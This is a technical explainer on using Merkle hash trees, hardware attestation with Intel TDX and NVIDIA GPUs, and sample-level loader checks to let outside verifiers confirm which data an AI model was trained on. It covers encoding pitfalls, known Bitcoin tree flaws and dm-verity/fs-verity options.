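# Merkle commitments to training datasets and sample-level logging of data loading

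## Training data, data loaders and what hardware attestation measures

A Merkle commitment to a training dataset is a short string of bytes that ties an AI model's developer to one exact collection of data. The string is the root of a hash tree, which combines the hashes of all samples in the collection into a single value. A sample is one unit of data, such as a document, a labeled image or a fixed-length run of text. The data loader is the program that reads samples from storage and passes them to the training code in groups. In sample-level logging, it records which samples went into each group. Together, the commitment and the log should let a verifier, someone other than the developer, check claims about a model's training data using better evidence than the developer's word.

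Developers already publish such claims. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two language models named Logos and Praxis, states that both models were trained on a sealed release of 806 hashed files containing 804,755,808,835 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and it gives a hash for the release. Anyone with a copy could recompute the hash and confirm that the copy is genuine, but the hash does not show whether the training run read those files and no others.

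Several kinds of verifier might want to settle that question. In *PAL*M*, which presents a system for proving properties of large generative models, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) name regulators and customers. They cite the European Union's AI Act as a law that requires models to meet certain properties, including data provenance. One claim they test has the form "this model is the output of this training procedure on this dataset", using the small language model GPT-2 and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Governments are another possible verifier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI development, and they expect many of the same mechanisms to serve domestic regulation. Training data is not one of the three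 policy goals they work through, but one of their mechanisms has a verifier re-run parts of a declared training job, which requires knowing what data was used.

### From files on disk to a weight update

*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes a common way to prepare text for training a language model. A tokenizer converts each document into token numbers, and the preparation script adds an end-of-text token after each document and writes the result to disk as one long array of 16-bit integers. During training, the program memory-maps this array, which means the operating system presents the file as ordinary memory and fetches a piece from disk only when the program accesses it. Each sample is a window of the array. For a window length of 1,024, the loader reads 1,025 consecutive tokens and uses the first 1,024 as the input and the last 1,024 as the target, so the model learns to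 predict each next token. Windows start at fixed offsets regardless of document boundaries, so one sample can hold the end of one document and the beginning of another.

PyTorch, a widely used training library, divides data loading among separate components (*torch.utils.data* documentation, 2025). A sampler produces a sequence of indices, often in random order. A dataset object takes an index and returns the sample stored there. A collate function then joins the samples into a batch, the group that the training code uses for one update. In large jobs, the main process draws the indices and sends them to worker processes, which read and transform the samples in parallel. By default, each worker loads two batches in advance, so a sample can be read without ever being used for training.

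What follows is a short loop, which a tutorial from PyTorch (2021) sets out line by line. The model makes predictions for the batch, a loss function scores them against the targets, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and an optimizer adjusts the weights. In the simplest form of the rule, with weights *w*, batch *B* and learning rate *η*, step *t* computes

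*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · (1/|*B*ₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*), summed over the samples *z* in *B*ₜ.

Practical optimizers carry extra state from step to step, but a sample still affects the weights through the batches that contain it. In *Think Twice*, Logos trained for 219,280 steps and Praxis for 191,870. If each run went through the corpus once, an average batch held about 3.67 million tokens for Logos and 4.19 million for Praxis. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of language models, gives a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the batches would hold about 448 and 512 samples. So the two models' batches differed throughout, even though both models trained on the same corpus, with the same hash.

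### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function *H* turns an input of any length into a fixed-length digest, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256 and 48 bytes for SHA-384. The same input always gives the same digest. If the function is secure, it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. Shortening the digest quickly weakens these guarantees. The section on data in *Think Twice* prints eight hexadecimal digits of a digest, or 32 bits, and a computer would need only about four billion trials to find other data that matched them.

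A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. To commit to a message *m*, the developer picks a random string *r* of fixed length and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. To open the commitment, the developer reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The scheme is *binding* if the developer cannot later open *c* to a different message. It is *hiding* if *c* gives an observer no usable information about *m* before the opening.

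A plain hash without *r* is still binding, but it hides only what an outsider cannot guess. Suppose a developer released the plain hash of every document in a corpus. A publisher who suspected that the corpus included one of its novels could hash its own copy and look for a match, provided the two files were identical byte for byte. The developer might consider this a leak, though it would benefit the publisher. A single hash over the entire corpus avoids this exposure, but then nobody can check one document without having all the others. A hash tree removes that difficulty.

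Binding ties the published value to the data it commits to, but it does not constrain which data a training program reads. To check that, a verifier needs evidence from the machine that ran the program.

### A trusted execution environment across processor and GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents or alter them unnoticed. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) does this for whole virtual machines. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the hardware. Software outside the virtual machine can still overwrite that memory, but the processor detects the change at the next read, and the virtual machine stops. As a result, the hypervisor, the host program that creates and schedules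 virtual machines, can no longer read their memory or change it unnoticed.

Large models train on GPUs, which sit outside the processor, so the protection has to extend to them too. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and relies on a confidential virtual machine on the processor side. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the two are joined. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. They then encrypt what they send each other and attach a tag that exposes any change in transit. Training programs start only after the GPU has passed attestation, a check of its identity and configuration.

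One virtual machine can hold up to eight GPUs in this way. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts traffic between those GPUs, but the older Hopper generation does not. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that training on eight Blackwell GPUs under TDX slowed by about 10 to 13 percent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. They did not measure transfers between machines, which the largest training runs depend on.

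### What the hardware measures and signs

The isolation is of little use to outsiders unless they can tell which software it protects. TDX therefore keeps measurements, which are SHA-384 digests, in dedicated registers. The table below follows Cheng and colleagues' layout and adds the field for software-supplied data.

| Field | Size | When it gets its value | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 48 bytes | While the host builds the virtual machine; fixed afterwards | Virtual firmware |
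| RTMR[0] | 48 bytes | During boot | Firmware data and configuration |
| RTMR[1] | 48 bytes | During boot | Operating-system kernel, initial file system, boot parameters |
| RTMR[2] | 48 bytes | During or after boot | Applications |
| RTMR[3] | 48 bytes | At any time while software runs | Reserved; software can put it to its own use |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | At each request for a report | Any bytes the software supplies |

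In TDX, the launch measurement (the hash of the software image at start) is spread over several registers. MRTD covers only the firmware, so a verifier who wants to know that a particular data loader is running also needs the boot registers, and whoever builds the image must make sure they cover the loader. One way is to put a hash of the disk image into the boot parameters, which RTMR[1] records, and have the kernel reject any block of the image that does not match. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) relies on this combination to protect the operating-system image from tampering.

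The four runtime registers (RTMRs) start at zero, and software changes them only by extension:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ value).

No instruction can set a register to a chosen value or undo an earlier extension. Adding the same values in a different order gives a different result, so a register's final state identifies the whole sequence that went into it, provided that somebody kept the values. Using this feature takes little code. Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes files through which a program inside the virtual machine can read each register and extend it by writing exactly 48 bytes, except for MRTD, which is read-only. The dstack design uses RTMR[3] to record the configuration and key of the software agent involved in its attestation, so that nobody can introduce a malicious agent unnoticed. A data loader could record a fact about its data in the same way.

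A remote verifier cannot rely on the registers inside the machine until their contents are signed. The virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module, Intel's management software, and supplies the 64 bytes of REPORTDATA. The processor returns the measurements and those bytes with a cryptographic tag that only the same machine can check. Intel's Quoting Enclave, a separate program, then checks the tag and signs the contents with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel, producing an attestation quote.

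To check a quote, the verifier follows the certificates to Intel and checks that nobody has revoked them and that the machine's security-relevant firmware is up to date. It also compares the registers with reference values for software it has already examined. If the verifier sent a fresh random number beforehand and finds it in REPORTDATA, the quote cannot be old. The GPU produces its own report, which covers its firmware and configuration but not the data that passes through it.

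The 64 bytes of REPORTDATA are too few to hold a record of training data, but they can hold a SHA-256 digest of that record and a 32-byte random number. The hardware copies these bytes without interpreting them, so a dishonest program can get a validly signed quote over a false digest. REPORTDATA is therefore only as trustworthy as the program that filled it in, which a verifier can identify from the measurements in the same quote.

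### The operator as adversary

The adversary throughout is the machine's operator, who controls the disk, network and host system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential mode, assumes that the operator controls the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and can monitor and manipulate traffic between the processor and GPU. For training data, the disk matters most. The operator can replace a file between two reads or restore an old version, and can delay or drop anything that arrives over the network. Cheng and colleagues add that the host can interfere with the virtual machine's clock and source of randomness, which is a problem for a loader that shuffles at random. The operator can also switch the machine off, since no TEE guarantees that a job will finish.

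The assumption is that the operator cannot read or silently change the protected memory, forge a quote or extract the signing keys. This requires trusting Intel and NVIDIA, and treating the flaws that researchers keep finding in such hardware as exceptions.

Confidential computing normally protects a customer from a cloud company. The customer writes and trusts the software inside the TEE, and the cloud company runs the host. With claims about training data, the developer may hold both roles, so the verifier can't trust the software just because it runs inside the TEE. The verifier has to read the loader's source code, work out which measurements an honest build would produce, and accept no others. Those measurements cover the program only as loaded. TDX does not stop a program's own bugs from diverting its execution, so a loader that mishandles a malformed file could do something it was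 not written to do.

### One loader, two training runs

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model on one million licensed news articles. The verifier has examined the loader, which reads every file in /data, and knows the correct measurements. The developer starts the virtual machine, mounts a disk with the million articles at /data and trains a model. The developer then starts the same image again with a second disk, on which text from pirated novels has replaced 50,000 of the articles, keeping the same file names and lengths.

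Both runs use the same firmware, kernel, boot parameters and loader, so MRTD and the boot registers are also the same. If REPORTDATA holds only the verifier's random number, the verifier cannot tell from the two quotes which data each run used. Both quotes are genuine, and the loader followed its source code in both runs. The runs still produce different models, and the developer can present either quote with either model.

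The loader could hash the files at the start and extend a runtime register with the result, which would make the two quotes differ. This works if the whole dataset fits into protected memory and stays there. As Chantasantitam and colleagues point out, however, large datasets remain on disk, and the loader fetches records from them during training. The operator could give the loader the licensed articles to hash, then swap in the novels before the first batch.

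## Committing to a corpus with a hash tree

A loader that fetches samples from disk throughout training has to check each one separately against a value the operator cannot change. A hash tree makes this possible with a single 32-byte hash. *Leaves of Hash* (2019), an introduction by the security company Trail of Bits, traces the structure to a patent Ralph Merkle filed in 1979. Merkle wanted to commit to a whole set of messages and later prove that one of them belonged to the set without revealing the rest, which is much the same problem a developer has with a training corpus.

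### A tree over four samples

Take a corpus of four news articles, numbered 0 to 3, each with a topic label and a note of its source. For article *i*, the developer draws a random string *r*ᵢ, called a salt, and computes a leaf hash:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(0x00 ‖ *r*ᵢ ‖ enc(*i*, textᵢ, labelᵢ, sourceᵢ))

Here 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero, and enc is a fixed rule for turning the fields into bytes. The developer then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs again, this time starting with the byte 0x01:

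*N*₀₁ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁)

*N*₂₃ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₂ ‖ *L*₃)

*R* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₁ ‖ *N*₂₃)

*R* is the root. The developer publishes it together with the number of samples, *n* = 4, and keeps the articles and salts. Changing one letter of article 2 would change *L*₂, therefore *N*₂₃, and therefore *R*.

Suppose a verifier asks for proof that article 2 belongs to the corpus. The developer hands over the article with its label and source, the salt *r*₂, the position 2, and two hashes, *L*₃ and *N*₀₁. Those two hashes are the inclusion proof. The verifier then takes three steps:

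1. Compute *L*₂ from the article, its label and source, its position and the salt.
2. Compute *N*₂₃ from *L*₂ and *L*₃.
3. Compute the root from *N*₀₁ and *N*₂₃, and compare it with the published *R*.

The article's position determines the order in which the verifier joins the hashes. In binary, 2 is 10, and the verifier reads the digits from right to left. The 0 means the verifier's hash goes on the left in step 2, and the 1 means it goes on the right in step 3. To pass off a different article as article 2, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash at one of these steps, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

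### What a leaf has to cover

The root commits only to the data in the leaves. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a ledger for training runs that computes the dataset's root from a hash tree over document IDs. Unless those IDs are hashes of the documents, a developer could rewrite every document without changing the root.

Labels need the same protection as the data they describe. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognize six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. Cars accounted for 84 percent of the recordings and trucks for less than 3 percent. Dahme relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5 percent of the dataset, without changing the audio. Over three runs, the resulting models classified 95.7 percent of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed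 at 87.6 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such relabeling, because misclassifying every truck can lower it by no more than the trucks' share of the data.

The result comes from one compact network, and the 48 labels were about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings available for training, so it is weak evidence of how few labels would matter in a large corpus. One row of the results also looks wrong, because it lists 192 flipped truck labels at a rate of 2 percent, which is more than the number of truck recordings in the training set. Regardless of the percentages, the labels sat in a separate file, so editing them would not have changed a hash over the audio.

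Dahme's remedy is a tree whose leaves cover the label and the features as well:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of the features)

The features are spectrograms, images of the sound that the network takes as input instead of the audio. Hashing them matters because an attacker could alter the spectrograms without changing the recordings or labels. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed root. But the pipeline builds the tree only after generating the features, so the signed root includes any data tampered with earlier. The design suits Dahme's adversary, an intruder or a dishonest annotator, but it would not detect a developer who mislabeled trucks before committing to the dataset.

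Source metadata also belongs in the leaf. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes each sample's source, its license and a digest of the preprocessing. Once the root is published, the developer cannot name a different license if a publisher complains, although the tree does not prove that the original license exists.

### An encoding with only one reading

Taken literally, Akgül and colleagues' formula is ambiguous because it joins text, label and metadata end to end. The text "Profit rose by 1" with the label "0" and the text "Profit rose by " with the label "10" both become "Profit rose by 10". If the metadata also match, the two samples have the same leaf hash, and the developer can open the leaf as either one without breaking the hash function. The usual fix is to put the fields in a fixed order and write each field's length before it. *Training Witnesses*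 (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, requires an injective encoding, in which different inputs never produce the same bytes. Dahme's formula mostly avoids the problem because digests all have the same length, so the encoding only has to mark the boundary between identifier and label.

The reverse problem occurs when one sample has two encodings. In Unicode, an accented letter can be one character or a plain letter followed by an accent, and the two versions hash differently although they look identical on screen. An honest developer could then fail a check because a program in the pipeline had normalized the text. Hashing the exact bytes the loader will read avoids this.

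Some designs also put the sample's position in the leaf, as the formula above does. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, both include it in their formal definitions of a hash tree. The path through the tree already fixes the position, so repeating it in the leaf is a second safeguard that helps most when an implementation gets the shape of the tree wrong.

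### Prefixes and the sample count

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) requires them in public logs of website certificates so that nobody can start from one list of entries and find a different list with the same root. RFC 6962, which it replaces, had the same rule, and pkg.go.dev (2025), a directory of Go software, lists the two bytes as constants in a library based on RFC 6962.

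If there were no prefixes and the leaves were plain hashes of the texts, *N*₀₁ would be the hash of the 64 bytes *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁. The developer could then claim that those 64 bytes were a sample, and present the same root as a commitment to two short strings of gibberish instead of four articles.

Bitcoin uses a hash tree without prefixes for the transactions in each block. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, a transaction of exactly 64 bytes can therefore pass for a pair of hashes, one of which leads to transactions that are not in the block. The flaw, CVE-2017-12842, threatens lightweight programs that check whether a block contains a payment but do not validate everything else in it. Exploiting it is difficult because the 64 bytes must also form a valid transaction. A text corpus has no such requirement, since web text is full of meaningless strings. A developer could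 commit to one of these strings and later, if it became useful, open it as two hashes that lead to two more documents.

Publishing the sample count also prevents much of this, because the count fixes the shape of the tree and so the length of every path. Laurie and colleagues store the count and a timestamp with the root. Their procedure for checking a proof uses the count to reject any position beyond the end of the list and any path of the wrong length. For a training corpus, the count also determines which positions exist, so if the corpus has four samples, a record claiming that a batch contained the sample at position 9 must be false.

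### Salts, and what they cost the verifier

Every inclusion proof discloses hashes of other samples. The proof for article 2 contains *L*₃, the leaf hash of its neighbor. If *L*₃ were a plain hash, anyone who saw the proof could test a guess about article 3, just as the publisher could test for its novel.

A hashed value is easiest to guess when it has few possibilities. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, documentation for digital credential software, gives the example of a hashed age. An attacker who knows that the age is between 18 and 100 can find it in at most 83 tries. A corpus has similar fields. When an article is public, an attacker may have to guess only its label and license, and a developer will use a limited number of each.

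*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF, adds a random salt to each hash to prevent such guessing. According to OpenWallet Foundation Labs, each salt must be random, at least 128 bits long and used only once.

Several designs for training data do not use salts in the data tree. Xu and colleagues salt their commitments to model weights but not the leaves of their data tree. Akgül and colleagues offer a private mode that proves membership without revealing which samples are in a batch, but in their public mode the trainer reveals the paths, which include the unsalted hashes of neighboring samples. Liu and Sharma instead key their hashes with secret material, so outsiders cannot compute them. A developer can combine salting and keying by deriving each salt from one secret key and the sample's position. The developer then needs to store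 only the key, and can reveal one salt without revealing anything about the others.

Salts protect the developer but limit what verifiers can check on their own. The publisher can no longer search for its novel without help from the developer or from a regulator who holds the salts. Identical samples also have different leaf hashes, so outsiders can't detect duplicates.

Salts also make it harder to prove that something is absent. An ordinary inclusion proof shows only presence. Trail of Bits describes a sparse tree, developed by Ben Laurie and Emilia Kasper of Google, that can also prove absence. It has 2²⁵⁶ places, nearly all of them empty, and the hash of an item's key determines its place. Proving that this place is empty shows that the item is missing. In a corpus, the place would have to be computed from the text alone, without a random salt, which gives up some of the secrecy the salt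 provides. The proof would also cover only exact copies, since removing one comma from a novel would change its place in the tree.

The published count can also show, for instance, how much data a developer managed to license. For credentials, the IETF recommends adding decoy hashes where the number of entries reveals information. Decoys seem a poor fit for a training corpus because nobody could open those leaves, and a verifier could not tell them from samples that the developer would rather hide.

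### An odd number of nodes

Four samples pair up evenly at every level, but most corpora do not. Bitcoin's original rule was to copy the last hash whenever a level had an odd number of them. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, pointed out that under this rule the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root. The rule pairs c in the first list with a copy of itself, which produces the same hash as the two c's in the second list. This can also happen higher in the tree. The list [a, b, c, d, e, f] has three nodes on its second level, so the rule copies the third, and the root equals that of [a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f].

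In Bitcoin, an attacker could use this to cut computers off from the network. The attacker would take a valid block, repeat some transactions so that the root did not change, and send it to a victim. The victim's software would reject the block as invalid and then ignore the genuine one, because it had the same hash. Voight waited to publish the attack, now numbered CVE-2012-2459, until at least 80 percent of the network was protected. The fix was to reject any block with repeated transactions. Even so, Bitcoin Optech reports that a variant came back in 2016 and lasted until 2017, and that developers fixed another in 2023.

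In 2026, Xu and colleagues specified the same copying rule for training data. Bitcoin's fix relies on the fact that no valid block contains the same transaction twice, so it is not available for a corpus, which may well contain the same text twice. A repeated sample enters more batches and has more influence on the weights, so a verifier has reason to care how many copies there are.

The rule can hide far more than one extra copy. With five samples, it copies the fifth at each level, so [a, b, c, d, e] has the same root as [a, b, c, d, e, e, e, e]. With 1,048,577 samples, one more than 2²⁰, the developer could train on a list of 2,097,152 entries, half of them copies of the last sample, and the root would still match. As Voight notes, the flaw only allows repetition, so the developer could not use it to add new text.

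Laurie and colleagues' rule copies nothing. It finds the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, puts that many in the left part of the tree and the rest in the right part, and then does the same within each part. For three samples, *L*₂ moves up alone:

*R* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *N*₀₁ ‖ *L*₂)

Seven samples are split into four and three, so an inclusion proof for the first sample has three hashes and a proof for the last has two. The sample count and the positions stored in the leaves would each also expose the copying trick, but they don't justify keeping a rule that allows it.

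Samples that genuinely occur more than once in the corpus need no special treatment. Each copy gets its own leaf, with its own position and salt, and the root fixes the number of copies.

### Sizes for 15 trillion tokens

This calculation assumes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length used for Olmo 3. It also assumes that leaves hold tokens. A later section discusses whether they should hold raw text instead.

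- Samples: 15 × 10¹² / 8,192 ≈ 1.83 billion
- Leaf hashes: 1.83 billion × 32 bytes ≈ 59 GB
- Depth of the tree: log₂(1.83 billion) ≈ 30.8, rounded up to 31
- Inclusion proof: at most 31 × 32 = 992 bytes

The nodes above the leaves take up about 59 GB more, and 16-byte salts would add 29 GB if the developer stored them. At four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 60 TB, so the tree adds about 0.2 percent. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would need about 17 hours to compute the leaves, and the work is easy to split among machines because no leaf depends on another.

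The developer could also publish one hash over all the files joined together, or a flat list with one hash per sample.

| Commitment | Published size | Needed to check one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Single hash of all files | 32 bytes | The whole corpus, 60 TB |
| Flat list of hashes | 59 GB | The sample and its entry in the list |
| Hash of the flat list | 32 bytes | The sample and the whole list, 59 GB |
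| Hash tree | 32 bytes and the count | The sample, its salt and up to 992 bytes |

A flat list of hashes is a reasonable choice for a verifier who checks many samples and has room to store it. After confirming the list once, the verifier needs one hash and one lookup per sample, compared with up to 32 hashes with a tree. A tree is better when each verifier checks only a few samples, however many verifiers there are, because none of them has to obtain the 59 GB list first.

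A coarser list is shorter, but checking one sequence against it means hashing more data. The release behind Logos and Praxis consists of 806 hashed files averaging about a billion tokens each. To check one sequence of 8,192 tokens, a verifier would have to hash an entire file, more than 100,000 times as long.

### Giving the root a date

A root needs a date, because otherwise the developer could choose it after training. The developer might train on one corpus, assemble a cleaner one the following year, and publish the cleaner corpus's root as if it dated from the original training run. The developer's own signature does not prove the date, since the developer can sign any date.

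The remedy is to record the root where others can see when it was added and nobody can remove it. In Akgül and colleagues' scheme, a notary, such as a registry or a blockchain, can record the dataset's root, a hash of the initial model, and a hash of the declared training program before training starts. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the data owner posts the root on a blockchain before the hired company starts training. A blockchain can plausibly serve this purpose because thousands of computers hold copies of it and each block has an approximate timestamp.

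Dahme suggests an append-only log and names git, Certificate Transparency and blockchains as candidates, but they are not equally good. In git, a system for tracking versions of source code, the person who makes an entry can set its date and later rewrite the history, so the date is credible only if outsiders copied the history at the time.

A log in the style of Certificate Transparency is stronger. The log is itself a hash tree, and its operator regularly signs the current root, size and time. Anyone who has kept an older root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the newer tree still begins with all the old entries in their original order. However, an operator could show different histories to different people. One regulator might see a log containing the root of the licensed corpus while another sees a log containing a different root, and each log would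 be internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party. Verifiers who compare their signed roots would detect the discrepancy.

When a commitment is recorded matters as much as where. Xu and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the training run on a blockchain, but the fingerprint includes a commitment to the final weights, so it cannot be created until training is over. Its date therefore cannot show that the developer had settled on the corpus before training.

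Even an early date shows only that the root existed by then. The developer could register several roots and later present the most convenient one. This is harder to hide if each entry must name the developer and the planned model and anyone can search the log. The run might also have started before the date. To rule that out, the run's records must include both the root and something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number from the verifier.

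### What a root leaves open

A root can be valid even when the data under it is unlawful, because the license in a leaf is the developer's own statement and hashing does not check whether it is true. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, make the authentication of raw data a separate step, for example by checking digital signatures that cameras attach to photographs. They also find that the next step, turning raw data into a training set, is not fully verifiable in current pipelines.

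The root does make inspection more productive, because the developer can no longer choose what to show. Suppose the developer from the earlier example had committed to the corpus in which pirated novels had replaced 50,000 of one million articles. If a verifier picks 60 positions at random and asks the developer to open them, the chance of finding at least one novel is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The same method exposes leaves that don't correspond to any data, because a developer who filled part of the tree with random strings would be unable to open those leaves. Rarer problems require checking more samples. To find one of Dahme's 48 flipped labels among 9,600 recordings with the same confidence, a verifier would have to listen to about 600 recordings. The method also can't catch problems an inspector wouldn't recognize, such as poisoned text that looks harmless.

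The root also does not show that the samples are meaningfully distinct. Two copies of an article that differ by a single space have unrelated hashes, so they appear in the tree as two different samples. A lightly reworded test question likewise has a hash unrelated to that of the original.

Finally, the developer could commit to the million licensed articles, open every sample the verifier asks for, and still train the model from the disk with the novels.

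## Checking each sample when it is read from disk

The developer in that last case goes undetected because nothing ties the root to the data that the loader reads during training. Hashing the files beforehand does not fix this, because the operator can replace them after the loader has checked the root and before it reads them again for each batch. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Dahme's pipeline allows it, since the trainer verifies the root before it loads any data. That check can catch an annotator who flipped some labels the week before, but not an operator who controls the disk while the job runs.

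The same gap can occur within a single sample. When a loader memory-maps the corpus, the operating system may drop part of the file from memory and later fetch it from disk again. If the loader hashes a mapped sample and then passes the same mapped addresses to the training code, the operator could supply the committed text for the first fetch and a pirated novel for the second. To prevent this, the loader has to copy the sample into protected memory, then hash and use that copy.

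### Hashing a corpus held in memory

If the whole corpus fits into protected memory, one hash is enough. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of PAL\*M, took this approach. Its training program runs in an SGX enclave, an older kind of Intel TEE that protects part of one program's memory instead of a whole virtual machine. It replaces Python's usual function for opening files with one that reads a file into the enclave and hashes it in the same pass. PyTorch can then pick samples in any order from a copy that the operator cannot alter, so random access requires only a memory read.

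The enclave reports the hash in its quote after training, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the dataset the developer named. A loader that already has the expected hash could make the comparison itself and not start if the hashes differ, so a changed sample would never reach the model.

Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32 percent to training time. However, the datasets were only 2 to 100 MB, and training ran on a CPU, where the larger text model took almost 60 hours despite having only about two million weights. A GPU would have shortened training without shortening the hashing, so this figure is a poor guide to large runs.

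The 15-trillion-token corpus in the earlier calculation takes up 60 TB, far more than one machine's memory, but a large cluster might hold it. Split across 1,000 virtual machines, it would take up 60 GB on each, less than half of the 128 GB that Chantasantitam and colleagues gave the virtual machine in their tests. Each machine could check its share once and keep it in memory, but it could then draw samples only from that share unless the machines exchanged samples over encrypted connections.

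Hashing whole files is riskier when the files stay on disk. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a framework for recording a model's history from data preparation to deployment. Each stage runs in a TEE, and a client program hashes every artifact that enters or leaves the stage, such as a dataset or a set of weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that a file hashed as a whole can still change after it is checked and before a program samples records from it. They also object that Atlas leaves the GPU outside the protected system.

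Spoczynski and colleagues' account of Atlas largely supports both objections. They present the hashes as a way to detect tampering between stages, which is narrower than checking every read, and they list GPU attestation among the remaining challenges. They write that the client continuously verifies new inputs, but it verifies artifacts rather than individual records. The first objection is weaker for the jobs they tested, fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results, because the data for such jobs usually fits in memory. Training overhead stayed under 8 percent in these preliminary tests. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a later system that works with Atlas and moves the hashing to an Intel GPU, but that system checks model files as PyTorch loads them, not training samples.

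For directories too large for memory, Duddu and colleagues' system also has an option to check each file against a manifest, a list of file hashes that one short hash can represent. This works well for images stored one to a file. A single text file may hold a billion tokens, so text has to be hashed in smaller units.

### An inclusion proof for every sample

The loader can check inclusion proofs itself. It needs the root and the sample count in protected memory, and the quote has to cover both so that the verifier knows which corpus the loader checked samples against. For each sample, the loader copies the text, its salt and its sibling hashes from disk into protected memory, then checks the proof using that copy and the position it requested. If the proof leads to the stored root, the loader passes the copy on. Otherwise, it stops the run.

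The check stops a changed sample before it reaches the parsing code or the model. Protecting the parsing code matters because a malformed record might exploit a bug there and take over the loader. A developer could still plant such a record before committing to the corpus, but the Merkle root would then cover the record, and an inspector might find it.

If the loader skipped damaged samples and carried on, the operator could remove any sample from training by corrupting it on disk. Stopping the run prevents this, though it may seem harsh when only one record in a billion is damaged.

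Chantasantitam and colleagues say the work needed for such a lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For 1.83 billion samples, a lookup needs at most 31 sibling hashes. A sample of 8,192 tokens is about 33 KB, which a core can hash in 33 microseconds at one gigabyte per second. Computing the hashes up to the root adds about 4 microseconds, because SHA-256 processes 128 bytes at each of the 31 steps.

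Fetching the sibling hashes could take longer than computing with them, since they may be in 31 different places on the disk. The loader can avoid most of these reads by keeping the upper levels of the tree in memory. If it has 59 GB of spare memory, it can instead load all the leaf hashes at the start and check them against the root. Checking a sample then takes one hash and one comparison, and the only extra disk read is for the salt.

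### Block checks in the operating system

The Linux kernel can check data before it reaches the loader, so the loader needs few changes. The Linux kernel documentation on *dm-verity* describes a hash tree whose leaves are the blocks of a whole disk or partition, each of, for example, 4,096 bytes. Whoever sets up the disk supplies the root hash. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree, and the read fails if the hashes do not lead to that root. The dstack design protects its operating-system image with this kind of check. A second disk holding the corpus could have its own root hash in the boot parameters, so that RTMR[1] would cover it.

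A verifier has to check the dm-verity options as well as the root hash. With check_at_most_once, the kernel verifies each data block only the first time it reads the block. According to the documentation, this detects changes made while the system was off but misses changes made while it is running. A training run that went through the corpus twice would read unchecked data on the second pass. With ignore_corruption, the kernel logs a bad block and returns it anyway.

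The second mechanism, fs-verity, protects individual files. According to the Linux kernel documentation on *fs-verity*, when a program enables it for a file, the kernel builds a hash tree, stores it on the disk and makes the file read-only. The kernel then verifies the file's data every time it fetches that data from disk, even if the file is memory-mapped, which closes the gap described above for mapped samples. If a check fails, an ordinary read returns an error, while a program using a memory map receives a signal that normally terminates it.

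The kernel enforces whichever tree accompanies the file, so the loader still has to get the file's digest from the kernel and compare it with an expected value. Otherwise, the operator could substitute an unprotected file, or a protected file with different contents. Getting the digest takes the same time for a file of any size. The tree does not cover file names, so the loader also needs to know which digest belongs to which part of the corpus.

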